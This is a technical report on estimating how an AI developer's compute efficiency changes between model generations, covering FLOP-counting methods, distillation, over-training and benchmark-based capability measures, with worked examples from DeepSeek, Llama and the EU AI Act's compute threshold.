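# How stable an AI developer's compute efficiency is from one model generation to the next

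## What compute efficiency is and what it means for it to drift

Compute efficiency is how much capability an AI developer gets from a given amount of training computation. It changes as developers find better data, architectures and training methods. The size and regularity of these changes from one model generation to the next determine what an outsider can infer about a new model from the computation used to train it.

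The amount of computation used to train a model is often among the first things outsiders learn about it. A developer may declare that it used 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model it has not yet released, or an analyst may estimate the figure from the developer's hardware. (One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part.) According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The provider can then argue that its model is weaker than its compute suggests. Outsiders who want to check that argument before release have only the developer's earlier models to judge by.

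Those models are a good guide if the developer turns compute into capability about as well as before, or improves at a known pace. Otherwise, the same 10²⁵ FLOP might produce a model much like the previous generation, or one that would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP to match with the previous recipe.

### From compute to capability

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. For a language model, it depends mainly on the number of parameters, or weights (the values that training adjusts), and the number of tokens (the fragments of text the model learns from). The usual estimate is six times the product of these two numbers. The Commission associates 10²³ FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold above, with a model of one billion parameters and a large dataset.

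In pre-training, developers train a model on enormous amounts of varied data to produce a base model. Post-training then refines the base model, for instance by showing it worked examples or rewarding good answers. Pre-training has historically driven most of the progress, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, notes that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. A forecast based on pre-training compute therefore misses a growing part of what makes a finished model good.

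Capability is harder to measure than compute. Researchers use benchmarks, which are standardised sets of tasks, and often combine several of them. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) condensed the scores of 77 base models on eight benchmarks into a few summary measures, the first of which captured nearly 80% of the variation between models. When that measure was plotted against the logarithm of training compute, models built with the same recipe fell close to a straight line, and compute accounted for more than 90% of the variation along each line. Open developers typically release only three to five sizes of a model, and three points can look straight by chance, so the result is persuasive because the pattern recurred across many groups of models.

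That line is the compute-to-capability curve. Its slope is the capability gained for each tenfold increase in compute, and its intercept sets the line's height. Ruan and colleagues give each recipe its own line and call the models on it a family, such as Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Because developers replace their recipes regularly, this report instead calls Llama 2 a generation and uses "family" for a developer's whole series of models, in this case Meta's Llama.

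Even with the recipe fixed, the fitted curve is only useful over a limited range. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which researchers fitted a curve to models trained with less compute and used it to predict the performance of the model trained with the most. For the models and benchmark tested, the forecasts were useful as long as the lower-compute models came within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. When the researchers used only smaller models, the errors grew and the curve became unreliable. A new generation adds another problem because the recipe itself has changed.

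### The compute multiplier

The standard measure of a change in recipe is the compute multiplier, which is how many times more compute the old recipe needs to reach the same result as the new one. Suppose a developer's models gain 10 points on a capability scale for every tenfold increase in compute. If the old recipe reaches 50 points with 10²⁴ FLOP and the new one reaches 50 points with 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, the compute multiplier is 4×.

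If the developer now spends 10²⁵ FLOP on the new recipe, the effective compute is the actual compute times the multiplier, or 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the old recipe's terms. On the old curve that corresponds to about 66 points, because a factor of four is 0.6 of a tenfold step. An outsider who assumed nothing had changed would have predicted 60.

The developer in the example can benefit in two ways. It can reach its old 50 points with a quarter of the compute, which also puts that score within reach of poorer competitors, or it can use as much compute as before and get a better model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls the first benefit the access effect and the second the performance effect. The forecasting problem is about the performance effect, because the outsider knows the compute and wants to predict the capability.

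A single multiplier fully describes an efficiency gain only if the old and new lines are parallel. If the new recipe also has a steeper slope, its advantage grows with scale. In small experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM design. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the transformer's advantage was 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶. Gundlach and colleagues were trying to explain an earlier estimate that pre-training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but at small scales they could account for less than 100× of it. A multiplier therefore needs to be stated with a compute level, and one measured on small models may not hold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

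Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, causes a different problem. The small model gains much of the teacher's ability with little compute, and the usual count leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the training compute. This apparent gain of more than thirtyfold shouldn't be counted as effective compute, because a developer can't use distillation to get beyond its best available teacher.

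### Level, drift and scatter

People use "efficiency" to mean three things that a forecaster needs to distinguish. A developer's level is how well it uses compute compared with other developers at the same time. Its drift is how far its curve moves between generations, stated as a compute multiplier. Scatter is how much efficiency varies among individual models from the same developer and period.

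If every developer becomes four times as efficient over a year, each has drifted by 4×, but their levels relative to one another haven't changed. A ranking of developers by efficiency therefore doesn't show how far any of them will move next. Confusing level with drift can also distort estimates of progress for the whole field, most of which are several-fold per year. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay, concedes that one of his own earlier papers implicitly treated all developers as equally efficient at any given date. If more efficient developers enter the data late, that assumption makes their higher level look like progress over time. One critic estimates that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate.

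*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the most direct attempt to separate these quantities. It relates the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning benchmark, to each model's training compute, release period and developer. It attributes the variation that these factors don't explain to the individual model.

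The estimated levels of compute efficiency vary widely across developers. DeepSeek is estimated to be 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times. The coefficients imply roughly 5 times for Meta and 7 times for Alibaba's Qwen. I would not rely on either end of that range.

Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on synthetic text, and estimates of their compute usually leave out the compute of the models that wrote that text. DeepSeek's efficiency figure is probably too low, because Mertens and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3's training compute at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That estimate counts all of the model's parameters, although the model uses only about one in eighteen of them for each token.

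Compute efficiency also varies widely between models. Among the ten main developers, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as compute-efficient on MMLU-Pro as one at the 10th, after allowing for developer and release period. Given the study's estimate of how scores rise with compute, that is roughly the difference between scoring 40% and 70% with the same compute. On a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, the factor is 186, perhaps because some developers trained specifically for mathematics.

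This analysis doesn't measure drift. It gives each developer one fixed level of compute efficiency for the whole two and a half years, so a developer that climbed from 2× to 12× would look much like one that stayed at 5×. It attributes changes shared by the whole field to the release period, and leaves changes specific to one developer in the residual, together with the scatter. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they had too few models per developer to let the levels vary over time. The 41× therefore includes real variation between sibling models, and may also include changes in developers' efficiency between generations.

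The difference matters to forecasters. A single new model that lands above the old curve may just be unusually good. If the small, medium and large models of a new generation all land above the curve by a similar factor, the recipe has probably improved, and the next model built with it should benefit too.

### Steady and erratic drift

A developer whose efficiency drifts a lot can still be easy to predict if it drifts by a similar factor each generation. Over three changes of generation, one hypothetical developer records multipliers of 3×, 3× and 3×, and another records 1×, 9× and 3×. Both end up 27 times as efficient, an average of 3× per generation. A forecast of 3× for the next generation is sensible for the first developer, but the second's record is compatible with anything from no gain to 9×. On the invented scale above, that range is a spread of 9.5 points for a model of known compute.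 A developer that improved tenfold every time would be easier to forecast than one that stagnated with occasional leaps or one that alternated between 1× and 4×.

So an outsider needs to know both how large the drift is and how much it varies. That variability is uncertain because few developers have released more than a handful of generations. Scatter adds further error, since even a perfectly steady developer sometimes releases a model that is better or worse than expected from its recipe.

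Existing forecasting methods mostly avoid this difficulty by assuming that the forecaster has already seen part of the new generation. In *Sloth*, Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) give all model families the same slopes but each family its own intercept, which they interpret as its efficiency in converting compute into skill. One model is enough to estimate that intercept, and in their main test they used a family's smallest model to predict its larger ones. They say the method's main limitation is that it usually needs at least one model from the family it is predicting. An outsider forecasting an unreleased generation has no such model and has to guess the new intercept from the old ones.

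Another option is to use the whole field as the guide instead of the individual developer. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed at a given level of pre-training compute, then checked whether this boundary still held for models released in the following months. The boundary held on four of six benchmarks, where the share of newer models above it stayed within two percentage points of what they expected. In mathematics it kept rising. This is encouraging, but the steps covered only about three months each, and a boundary set by the best models in the field can stay still while a particular developer gets closer to it or falls behind.

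### Why open families are the test bed

Measuring drift requires data on a developer's compute and capability over several generations, and open-weight developers come closest to supplying both. They publish their models' weights, so anyone can run old and new models through the same tests under the same conditions. They often publish parameter and token counts too, which outsiders can use to work out the compute. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of Mistral and DeepSeek all have several generations to compare, but disclosure is uneven, and Mertens and colleagues had to collect many token counts by hand.

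Closed developers disclose much less. For the largest proprietary models, Mertens and colleagues relied on a third party's estimates of parameters and tokens, which they describe as substantially uncertain. Any error in those estimates carries over to the efficiency figure. If the compute estimate is three times too high, the model looks three times less efficient than it is. GPT-4.5 appears inefficient by OpenAI's own standards in their analysis, but its compute is one of the estimated figures, so the result could reflect the model itself or an error in the estimate.

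Closed developers may also behave differently from open ones. According to an analysis listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. Anyone extrapolating along an unchanged curve would have expected GPT-5 to be the weaker model. Open developers can change their approach in this way too, but outsiders are more likely to see the change in the published details. A developer behind the frontier can also learn from stronger models through distillation, which may make its curve jump. The developer with the strongest model has no stronger one to distill from, so drift measured on open families could overstate how far a leading closed developer's curve will move.

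## Counting the training compute behind each generation

An error in one generation's compute count directly affects the measured drift, but if the counts for both generations are too high by the same factor, the errors cancel. Counting every generation the same way therefore matters more than getting any one total exactly right.

### From parameters and tokens to FLOP

A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token. To make a prediction, it performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, or 4 FLOP per parameter. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP, which is the usual estimate. For 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that is 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

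D is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter* notes, for example, that Meta reached 1.4 trillion tokens for the 65-billion-parameter Llama by sampling parts of its data more than once.

The rule ignores the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. It also ignores recomputation, which some developers use to save memory. They discard intermediate results and calculate them again, which requires an extra forward pass. *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021) includes that pass in its totals, which makes them about a third higher. If a developer's published figure included recomputation for one generation and not the next, drift would be off by about a third. Applying 6ND to every model avoids this error.

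For mixture-of-experts models, N has to be the number of active parameters, meaning those used for a given token. Some layers in these models contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The 2021 paper's formula for such models leaves out the number of experts, because adding experts makes the model bigger without adding operations. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training publicly shared models, also uses active parameters, with a correction for routing overhead.

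### Checking the count against chip-hours

The second method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the chip-hours (converted to seconds) by the chip's peak speed and by utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that training achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts typical utilisation at 30–50% for large training runs. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because developers often don't report utilisation, so the analyst has to guess it.

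DeepSeek-V3 is a good test because DeepSeek published nearly everything needed for both methods. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Pre-training took 2.664 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or about 9.6 billion chip-seconds. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that each chip ran at 385 to 432 trillion FLOP per second, depending on how one counts attention, which is 39 to 44% of a peak of about 989 trillion.

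| Method | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek's figure of 250 billion FLOP per token × 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Chip-seconds × reported speed | 3.7–4.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Chip-seconds × peak speed × 30–50% | 2.8–4.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 × 671 billion total parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |

The second and third rows agree partly because both depend on the developer's own count of FLOP per token. The developer uses that count to calculate its utilisation, so multiplying the utilisation by the chip-hours mostly gives the same count again. The fourth row is the more useful check because an outsider can calculate it from just the chip type and the hours.

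The compute figure in the last row is physically impossible. To perform 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the reported time, each chip would have had to run at more than six times its peak speed. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit number format that in theory doubles the peak speed, but each chip would still have had to run at more than three times that doubled peak.

The 8-bit format can also lead an outsider to overestimate training compute. DeepSeek measured its utilisation against the 16-bit peak, and applying 30–50% utilisation to the 8-bit peak instead would have given a count twice as high.

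Utilisation can also fall when a developer moves to a mixture-of-experts design. In small-scale experiments for *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), average utilisation was 35.7% for models with one expert and 22.0% for models with 32. Assuming 35.7% for the 32-expert models would overstate their compute by about 1.6×. DeepSeek seems to have avoided most of this loss through engineering, since its utilisation of 39–44% is close to the 38–43% that *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports for Llama 3.1, a dense model.

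The check also catches simple slips. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) lists runs totalling 7.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and estimates that they took about 4,900 GPU-hours at 400 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed the stated total would take less than five GPU-hours, so one of the two figures must be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

### What the wrong parameter count does

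Mertens and colleagues give no separate rule for mixture-of-experts models, and their compute estimate for DeepSeek-V3, which counts total parameters, is about 18 times too high. From that estimate, their regression predicts a much higher score and attributes the shortfall to the developer and the model. The regression predicts the logit of the score, ln(score / (1 − score)), which rises by 0.79 with each tenfold increase in compute. An 18-fold overstatement therefore adds about 1.0 to the predicted logit, enough to raise a predicted score from 50% to 73%.

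A table in their appendix compares DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 2 70B and credits 1.5 logits of the improvement to additional compute. With the right count that falls to about 0.5, and the other 1.0 belongs to better efficiency. (The table's remaining terms are harder to use, because its four components add up to 1.2 and the stated total is 2.5.)

The correction would raise DeepSeek's overall level of 2.3× by more if more of its models in the sample have the same problem. With the slope held fixed, the level would be about 5× if training compute were overstated 18-fold for a quarter of them, and about 42× if it were for all of them.

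Counting all of a model's parameters instead of only the active ones distorts drift if the size of the error changes between generations. DeepSeek-V2 has 236 billion parameters, of which 21 billion are active, so counting them all overstates its compute about 11-fold. Making this mistake for both V2 and V3 would understate the drift between them by a factor of 1.6. Between a dense generation and V3, the factor would be 18, and a large improvement would look like a large decline.

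### Undisclosed token counts

Some developers publish a model's size but not how much data they used. For example, Tramel's *Synthetic pretraining tracker* lists the token count of xAI's Grok-1 as undisclosed. Using the previous generation's count instead will usually give too low a figure. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, training tokens per active parameter in open-weight language models have grown 3.1× a year since 2022. If a developer tripled its data and the analyst assumed no change, the estimated drift would be three times too high.

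Researchers can also infer a model's compute from its benchmark scores, by finding how much compute other models needed to reach the same scores. This is circular for measuring drift. If the comparison models are the developer's previous generation, the method attributes every improvement to extra compute, so the measured drift is always 1×. Epoch AI uses such estimates for some models but says to exclude them from any analysis of how benchmarks relate to compute.

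The estimate should use chip-hours if the developer reports them. Otherwise, it should use a range for the token count, not a single figure, and carry that range through to the drift. The range can easily be too wide to be useful. Even Epoch AI's "confident" label means only 90% confidence that a figure is within a factor of three. If two generations each had an independent error of that size, the drift between them would be uncertain by a factor of 4.7, which is as large as many of the changes one might hope to detect. The close agreement for DeepSeek-V3 suggests that estimates are much more accurate for fully disclosed models.

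### Continued training and pruning

A developer may build a new model by training an older checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) on new data instead of starting from scratch. If the old model had seen 15 trillion tokens and the developer adds 3 trillion, counting only the new tokens makes the compute estimate six times too low and the drift estimate six times too high.

The remedy is to add up the compute from every stage that contributed to the final weights, using the parameter count that applied at each stage. Epoch AI likewise includes the compute of any pretrained base model in its totals. Using the parameter count for each stage matters for upcycling, in which a developer turns a dense checkpoint into a mixture-of-experts model and continues training. The full sum may make the drift estimate slightly too low, since the developer used a worse recipe in the older stages, but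 this error is usually much smaller than the one the full sum corrects.

Pruning is harder to account for. The developer removes part of a trained model and briefly retrains what is left. Suppose it cuts the earlier 8-billion-parameter model down to 4 billion and retrains it on 0.1 trillion tokens. The retraining takes 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, 300 times less than the parent's training. Counting only the retraining makes the small model look absurdly efficient and drift far too high. But if the parent's compute is included, the pruned model looks wasteful, because its total includes all of the larger model's training compute and it has lost some of that model's ability.

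The fit should therefore exclude pruned models and use their parents instead. Including pruned models can have a large effect on estimates of progress. Mertens and colleagues find that the compute needed for a score of 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers. The endpoint of that fall is Nvidia's Minitron 4B, a pruned model whose listed compute, 10²¹·⁴ FLOP, corresponds to only about 0.1 trillion tokens. Much of the 50-fold fall may come from omitting the parent's compute.

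### Distillation and synthetic data

With distillation, the missing compute is what it takes to train the teacher and to run it. A dense teacher with 405 billion parameters uses about 810 billion FLOP to process one token, whereas training an 8-billion-parameter student on that token takes 48 billion. If the teacher processes all of the student's training data, running it takes about 17 times as much compute as training the student. Leaving out both the teacher's training and its running makes the estimated drift too high, particularly if the developer has only just started distilling.

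The European Union's rules go to the other extreme. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a distilled model's count must include the original model's compute. This makes sense for regulation, since it stops developers from escaping the rules by releasing a small copy of a large model. But it overcounts when the goal is to measure efficiency, because the developer may have built the teacher for its own sake and used it for several students. If the teacher and student above each trained on 15 trillion tokens, including the teacher's training would raise the student's count about fiftyfold and make the drift estimate much too low.

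It is better to measure drift on models the developer didn't distil, which are often the largest in each generation. If there are none, the drift calculated from the distilled models' own compute is an upper bound.

Synthetic data raises much the same problem, except that the teacher writes some of the training text. Generating a token takes about as many operations as processing one, so with the same two models, generating 6% of the student's training data takes as much compute as the student's entire training. That assumes the developer keeps every draft. If it keeps one in ten, generation takes ten times as much compute.

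PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that providers must include the compute used to generate synthetic data in their totals. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission to the German parliament's lobby register, asks for this requirement to be dropped. It argues that the compute isn't directly connected to the data used in the final training run, because developers are unlikely to use a whole generated dataset.

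That is a weak reason to count the compute used to generate synthetic text as zero, but it does show why an outsider can't work out that compute from the published token count. Tramel's tracker records the synthetic share of models' training data, but the share is still to be determined for some models. The practical choice is therefore to leave this compute out for every model generation and note the synthetic share wherever the developer discloses it. If the share has risen, or the developer has switched to a stronger model to write the text, the measured drift is probably too high.

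### Post-training

Post-training used to take a very small share of training compute. For V3, DeepSeek reports that it took 5,000 of 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 0.2%. Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well, can take much more. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate the attempts, another to evaluate them with a reference model, and a normal training step, for a total of about 10 FLOP per parameter for each generated token. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a trillion such tokens would add 8 × 10²² FLOP, or 11% of its pre-training compute.

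The 0.2% also understates post-training's contribution to V3, because DeepSeek used that stage to distill reasoning ability from one of its R1 models, whose own training isn't in the total. An analyst who compares finished models but counts only pre-training compute will tend to overestimate the drift in compute efficiency, and the error will grow as developers do more post-training.

The cleanest solution is to use the scores of base models and count only pre-training compute, including any later stage that teaches the model to handle longer texts (for V3, that stage added 4.5% to the chip-hours). When a developer releases only the finished model, the count has to include post-training compute. Both counts exclude failed runs and preliminary experiments, because DeepSeek leaves them out of its total and few outsiders could estimate them.

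The compute figure the outsider receives for the next model may follow a different definition. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for the AI Act have an annex on what training compute includes, and according to PPC Land, the total covers compute used for fine-tuning and synthetic data. If these took up a third of a declared 10²⁵ FLOP, only 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP should be used with a curve fitted to pre-training compute, and entering the full amount would make the forecast too high.

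### Over-training

Even an exact count of training compute can mislead readers about how good a recipe is, because a developer can choose to use its compute inefficiently. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed how much the split between model size and data matters. They trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and used about four times as much data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

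They described the pattern with a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the added loss from limited parameters, and the third is the added loss from limited data. With fixed compute, a model with more parameters trains on fewer tokens, so the best model balances these two losses.

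*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the original constants fitted the data poorly, partly because the fitting procedure had stopped too early. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which imply a best ratio of around 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that this ratio barely changes with scale because α and β are nearly equal.

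A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. With the corrected constants, its size penalty is 0.173 and its data penalty is 0.032, for a total of 0.205. Most of the avoidable loss comes from the model's small size, so adding more data would help little.

The model that reaches the same loss with the least training compute has the smallest N × D for which the size and data penalties still total 0.205. At that minimum, α times the size penalty equals β times the data penalty, so the penalties are about 0.105 and 0.100 respectively. Solving for N and D gives 34 billion parameters and 0.64 trillion tokens. That model would take 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, whereas the actual one took 7.2 × 10²³, so the developer used about 5.5 times as much compute as it needed for that loss.

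A developer has good reason to give a smaller model extra training, because the smaller model needs less than a quarter as much compute for each token it processes or writes. A popular model may handle enough text to save many times the compute used for the extra training. But this choice makes the developer look 5.5 times less efficient on a plot of capability against training compute.

This affects drift if the amount of over-training changes. Suppose a developer had trained its previous 8-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens. That model used only 1.8 times the optimal compute, so moving to 15 trillion tokens would look like a drift of about 0.3×, even with exactly the same recipe. Open-weight developers have been moving this way. Epoch AI reports that recent open-weight models use about 20 times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla ratio. Uncorrected estimates of drift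 will therefore tend to be too low.

Over-training can also change the slope within a generation. Developers may train small and large models on the same data, which over-trains the small ones more. On 15 trillion tokens, a model with 8 billion parameters uses 5.5 times the compute that a model with the ideal ratio of data to parameters would need to perform as well, while one with 70 billion uses only 1.7 times. The line through the two will be steeper than it would be if both had the ideal ratio, so an outsider who extended it to a much larger model would probably overestimate that model's performance.

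Dividing each model's compute by its excess corrects for this, so 7.2 × 10²³ becomes 1.3 × 10²³. The correction is useful but rough. With the original constants, the excess for the 8-billion-parameter model is only 2.5×, and the apparent drift in the example above is 0.5×. The experiments behind both sets of constants went up to about 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of what this model used. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula became less accurate as the compute gap between the fitted and predicted models grew. The ideal ratio also depends on the data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite evidence that better data calls for fewer tokens per parameter, which would make the true excess larger.

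For mixture-of-experts models, it isn't clear which parameter count to use. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter, which looks like heavy over-training, but only 22 per parameter when all parameters are counted. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses the total and finds that the Chinchilla rule gives 13.4 trillion tokens, close to the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used. The formula comes from dense models and can't be used to decide which count is right, so it's safer not to correct mixture-of-experts models at all.

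For dense models, it makes sense to report drift both with and without the correction for over-training. The uncorrected figure is better for forecasting if the developer seems likely to over-train its next model about as much as the last, since the outsider knows only the actual compute. The corrected figure better measures how much the recipe has improved. If it is much higher than the uncorrected figure, and the developer then trains a large model close to the ideal ratio, that model could be considerably stronger than the uncorrected forecast.

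## Choosing a measure of capability that stays comparable over time

Training compute gives each model's horizontal position on the curve, and a capability score gives its vertical position. The score has to mean the same thing for a 2023 model as for one released three years later. The test must be hard enough to separate the newest models and easy enough to separate the oldest, and every generation must be tested with the same prompts and marking. Later models also shouldn't score higher merely because they were trained on that kind of test, which is the hardest condition to meet.

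### One benchmark on a logit scale

The simplest measure is the score on a single benchmark, converted to a logit. Scores rise slowly with compute near the bottom of the range, quickly in the middle and slowly near the top, and the logit turns that S-shape into a nearly straight line. Mertens and colleagues used this approach for MMLU-Pro.

Converting accuracy to logits works badly when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. A rise from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 logits, while a rise from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. Mertens and colleagues found a slope of 0.79 logits per tenfold increase in compute. At that slope, the first rise corresponds to a compute multiplier of 1.12× and the second to nearly 8×. A few questions with wrong answer keys could produce or hide a one-point change in accuracy.

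A model that knows nothing scores about 25% by guessing on a test with four options, so low scores need to be rescaled before they are converted to logits, by subtracting the chance level and dividing by the range that remains. A rise from 30% to 35% equals 0.77 logits with rescaling, but only 0.23 without it. An analyst who skips this step will underestimate progress among weak models, which are usually the older and smaller ones.

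A single benchmark is useful as long as every model being compared scores well above chance and well below the ceiling. This may hold across two neighbouring generations but seldom across four.

### Stitching benchmarks together

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by placing models and benchmarks on a common scale. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

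where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is the inverse of the logit, so the logit of the score equals α(C − D). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The single-benchmark method is the special case in which D is 0 and α is 1.

The advantage is that two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a new one scores 73% on a hard benchmark. A third model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have an α of 1 and the easy one has a difficulty of 0, the old model's capability is 0 and the third model's is 2. The hard benchmark's difficulty must then be 3, which puts the new model's capability at 4.

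Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks this way, using 1,324 scores. That is less than a fifth of the possible pairs, so the scale depends heavily on models scored on several benchmarks, and they dropped any model with three or fewer scores. Because the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a commonsense test, to 0 and its α to 1. The fit uses no information about release dates or training compute, so an analyst measuring drift can plot capability against compute without having assumed how the two are related.

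Some evidence suggests that the combined scale captures more about a model's ability than the individual benchmarks do. Ho and colleagues compared it with time horizons, which measure a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete at a given success rate take humans. The combined scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The science benchmark GPQA Diamond alone accounted for 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%.

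The scale also has weaknesses. Some of the scores come from outside sources that didn't run every model in the same way. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so the fit probably overestimates how hard those benchmarks are. Because the scale uses benchmark averages instead of answers to individual questions, splitting one benchmark into two would double that benchmark's weight.

A single number also leaves out differences between skills. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. If a developer's new recipe is four times as efficient in mathematics and no more efficient in knowledge, an index that weights the two equally will show a gain of about 2×, which is too low for mathematics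 and too high for knowledge.

An outsider studying open model families can avoid some of these problems by running the same benchmarks on every generation and stitching together only those results. The slope of capability against compute still needs care, because the slopes Ho and colleagues fitted to three Llama generations differ considerably.

### Training on the test task

Stitching benchmarks into one scale can't correct for practice with a question format. If newer models have had more practice at multiple-choice questions, their scores rise on every multiple-choice benchmark, and so does their measured capability on the combined scale.

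Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". They distinguish it from training on the test questions themselves and don't regard it as cheating. A developer might include question-and-answer data in pre-training, as Alibaba did for Qwen, or choose the mix of training data that gives the best benchmark results, as Meta did for Llama 3. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, which scores pre-training documents by their similarity to benchmark examples.

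The study dates from 2024 and covers 56 base models, the newest from June of that year. They range from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and all have known token counts, so the compute estimates use the 6ND rule. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided the models at November 2023, because developers' technical reports began to mention these practices around then. They fitted

accuracy = a × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

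where C is now pre-training compute, r is the score from guessing and c is the point on the log-compute scale at which models start to beat guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, which makes θ the average lead of newer models at equal compute.

That lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The researchers then gave every model the same additional training and tested it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones only a little, so the gap shrank to about half a point on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from zero.

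Suppose MMLU scores rise by 20 points with each tenfold increase in compute. The original lead would then equal a compute multiplier of 2.3×, and a half-point lead would equal 1.06×.

The result held up in several checks:

- Fine-tuning only the older models on the same data gave them a lead over their untouched copies of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, close to the lead of the newer models. Training both groups further removed it.
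- Moving the dividing date to September 2023 or January 2024 made little difference.
- The standard settings had made Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2 and three other models worse, all of them in the newer group, so the researchers trained those more gently. Even when they gave each newer model its best setting on MMLU, the gap changed by only one point.

The newer models' lead depended heavily on the format of the questions. ARC and HellaSwag are usually run as "cloze" tests, in which the model isn't given a list of options and the evaluator checks which answer it rates as the most likely continuation. In that format the newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Switching MMLU from multiple choice to cloze cut their lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. The newer models had mostly become better at answering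 multiple-choice questions, and there was little sign that they knew more for the same compute.

The extra training also changed comparisons between developers. Before it, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly more efficient than Llama 2, and EleutherAI's Pythia models scored no better than chance. Afterwards, all three model families followed much the same curve.

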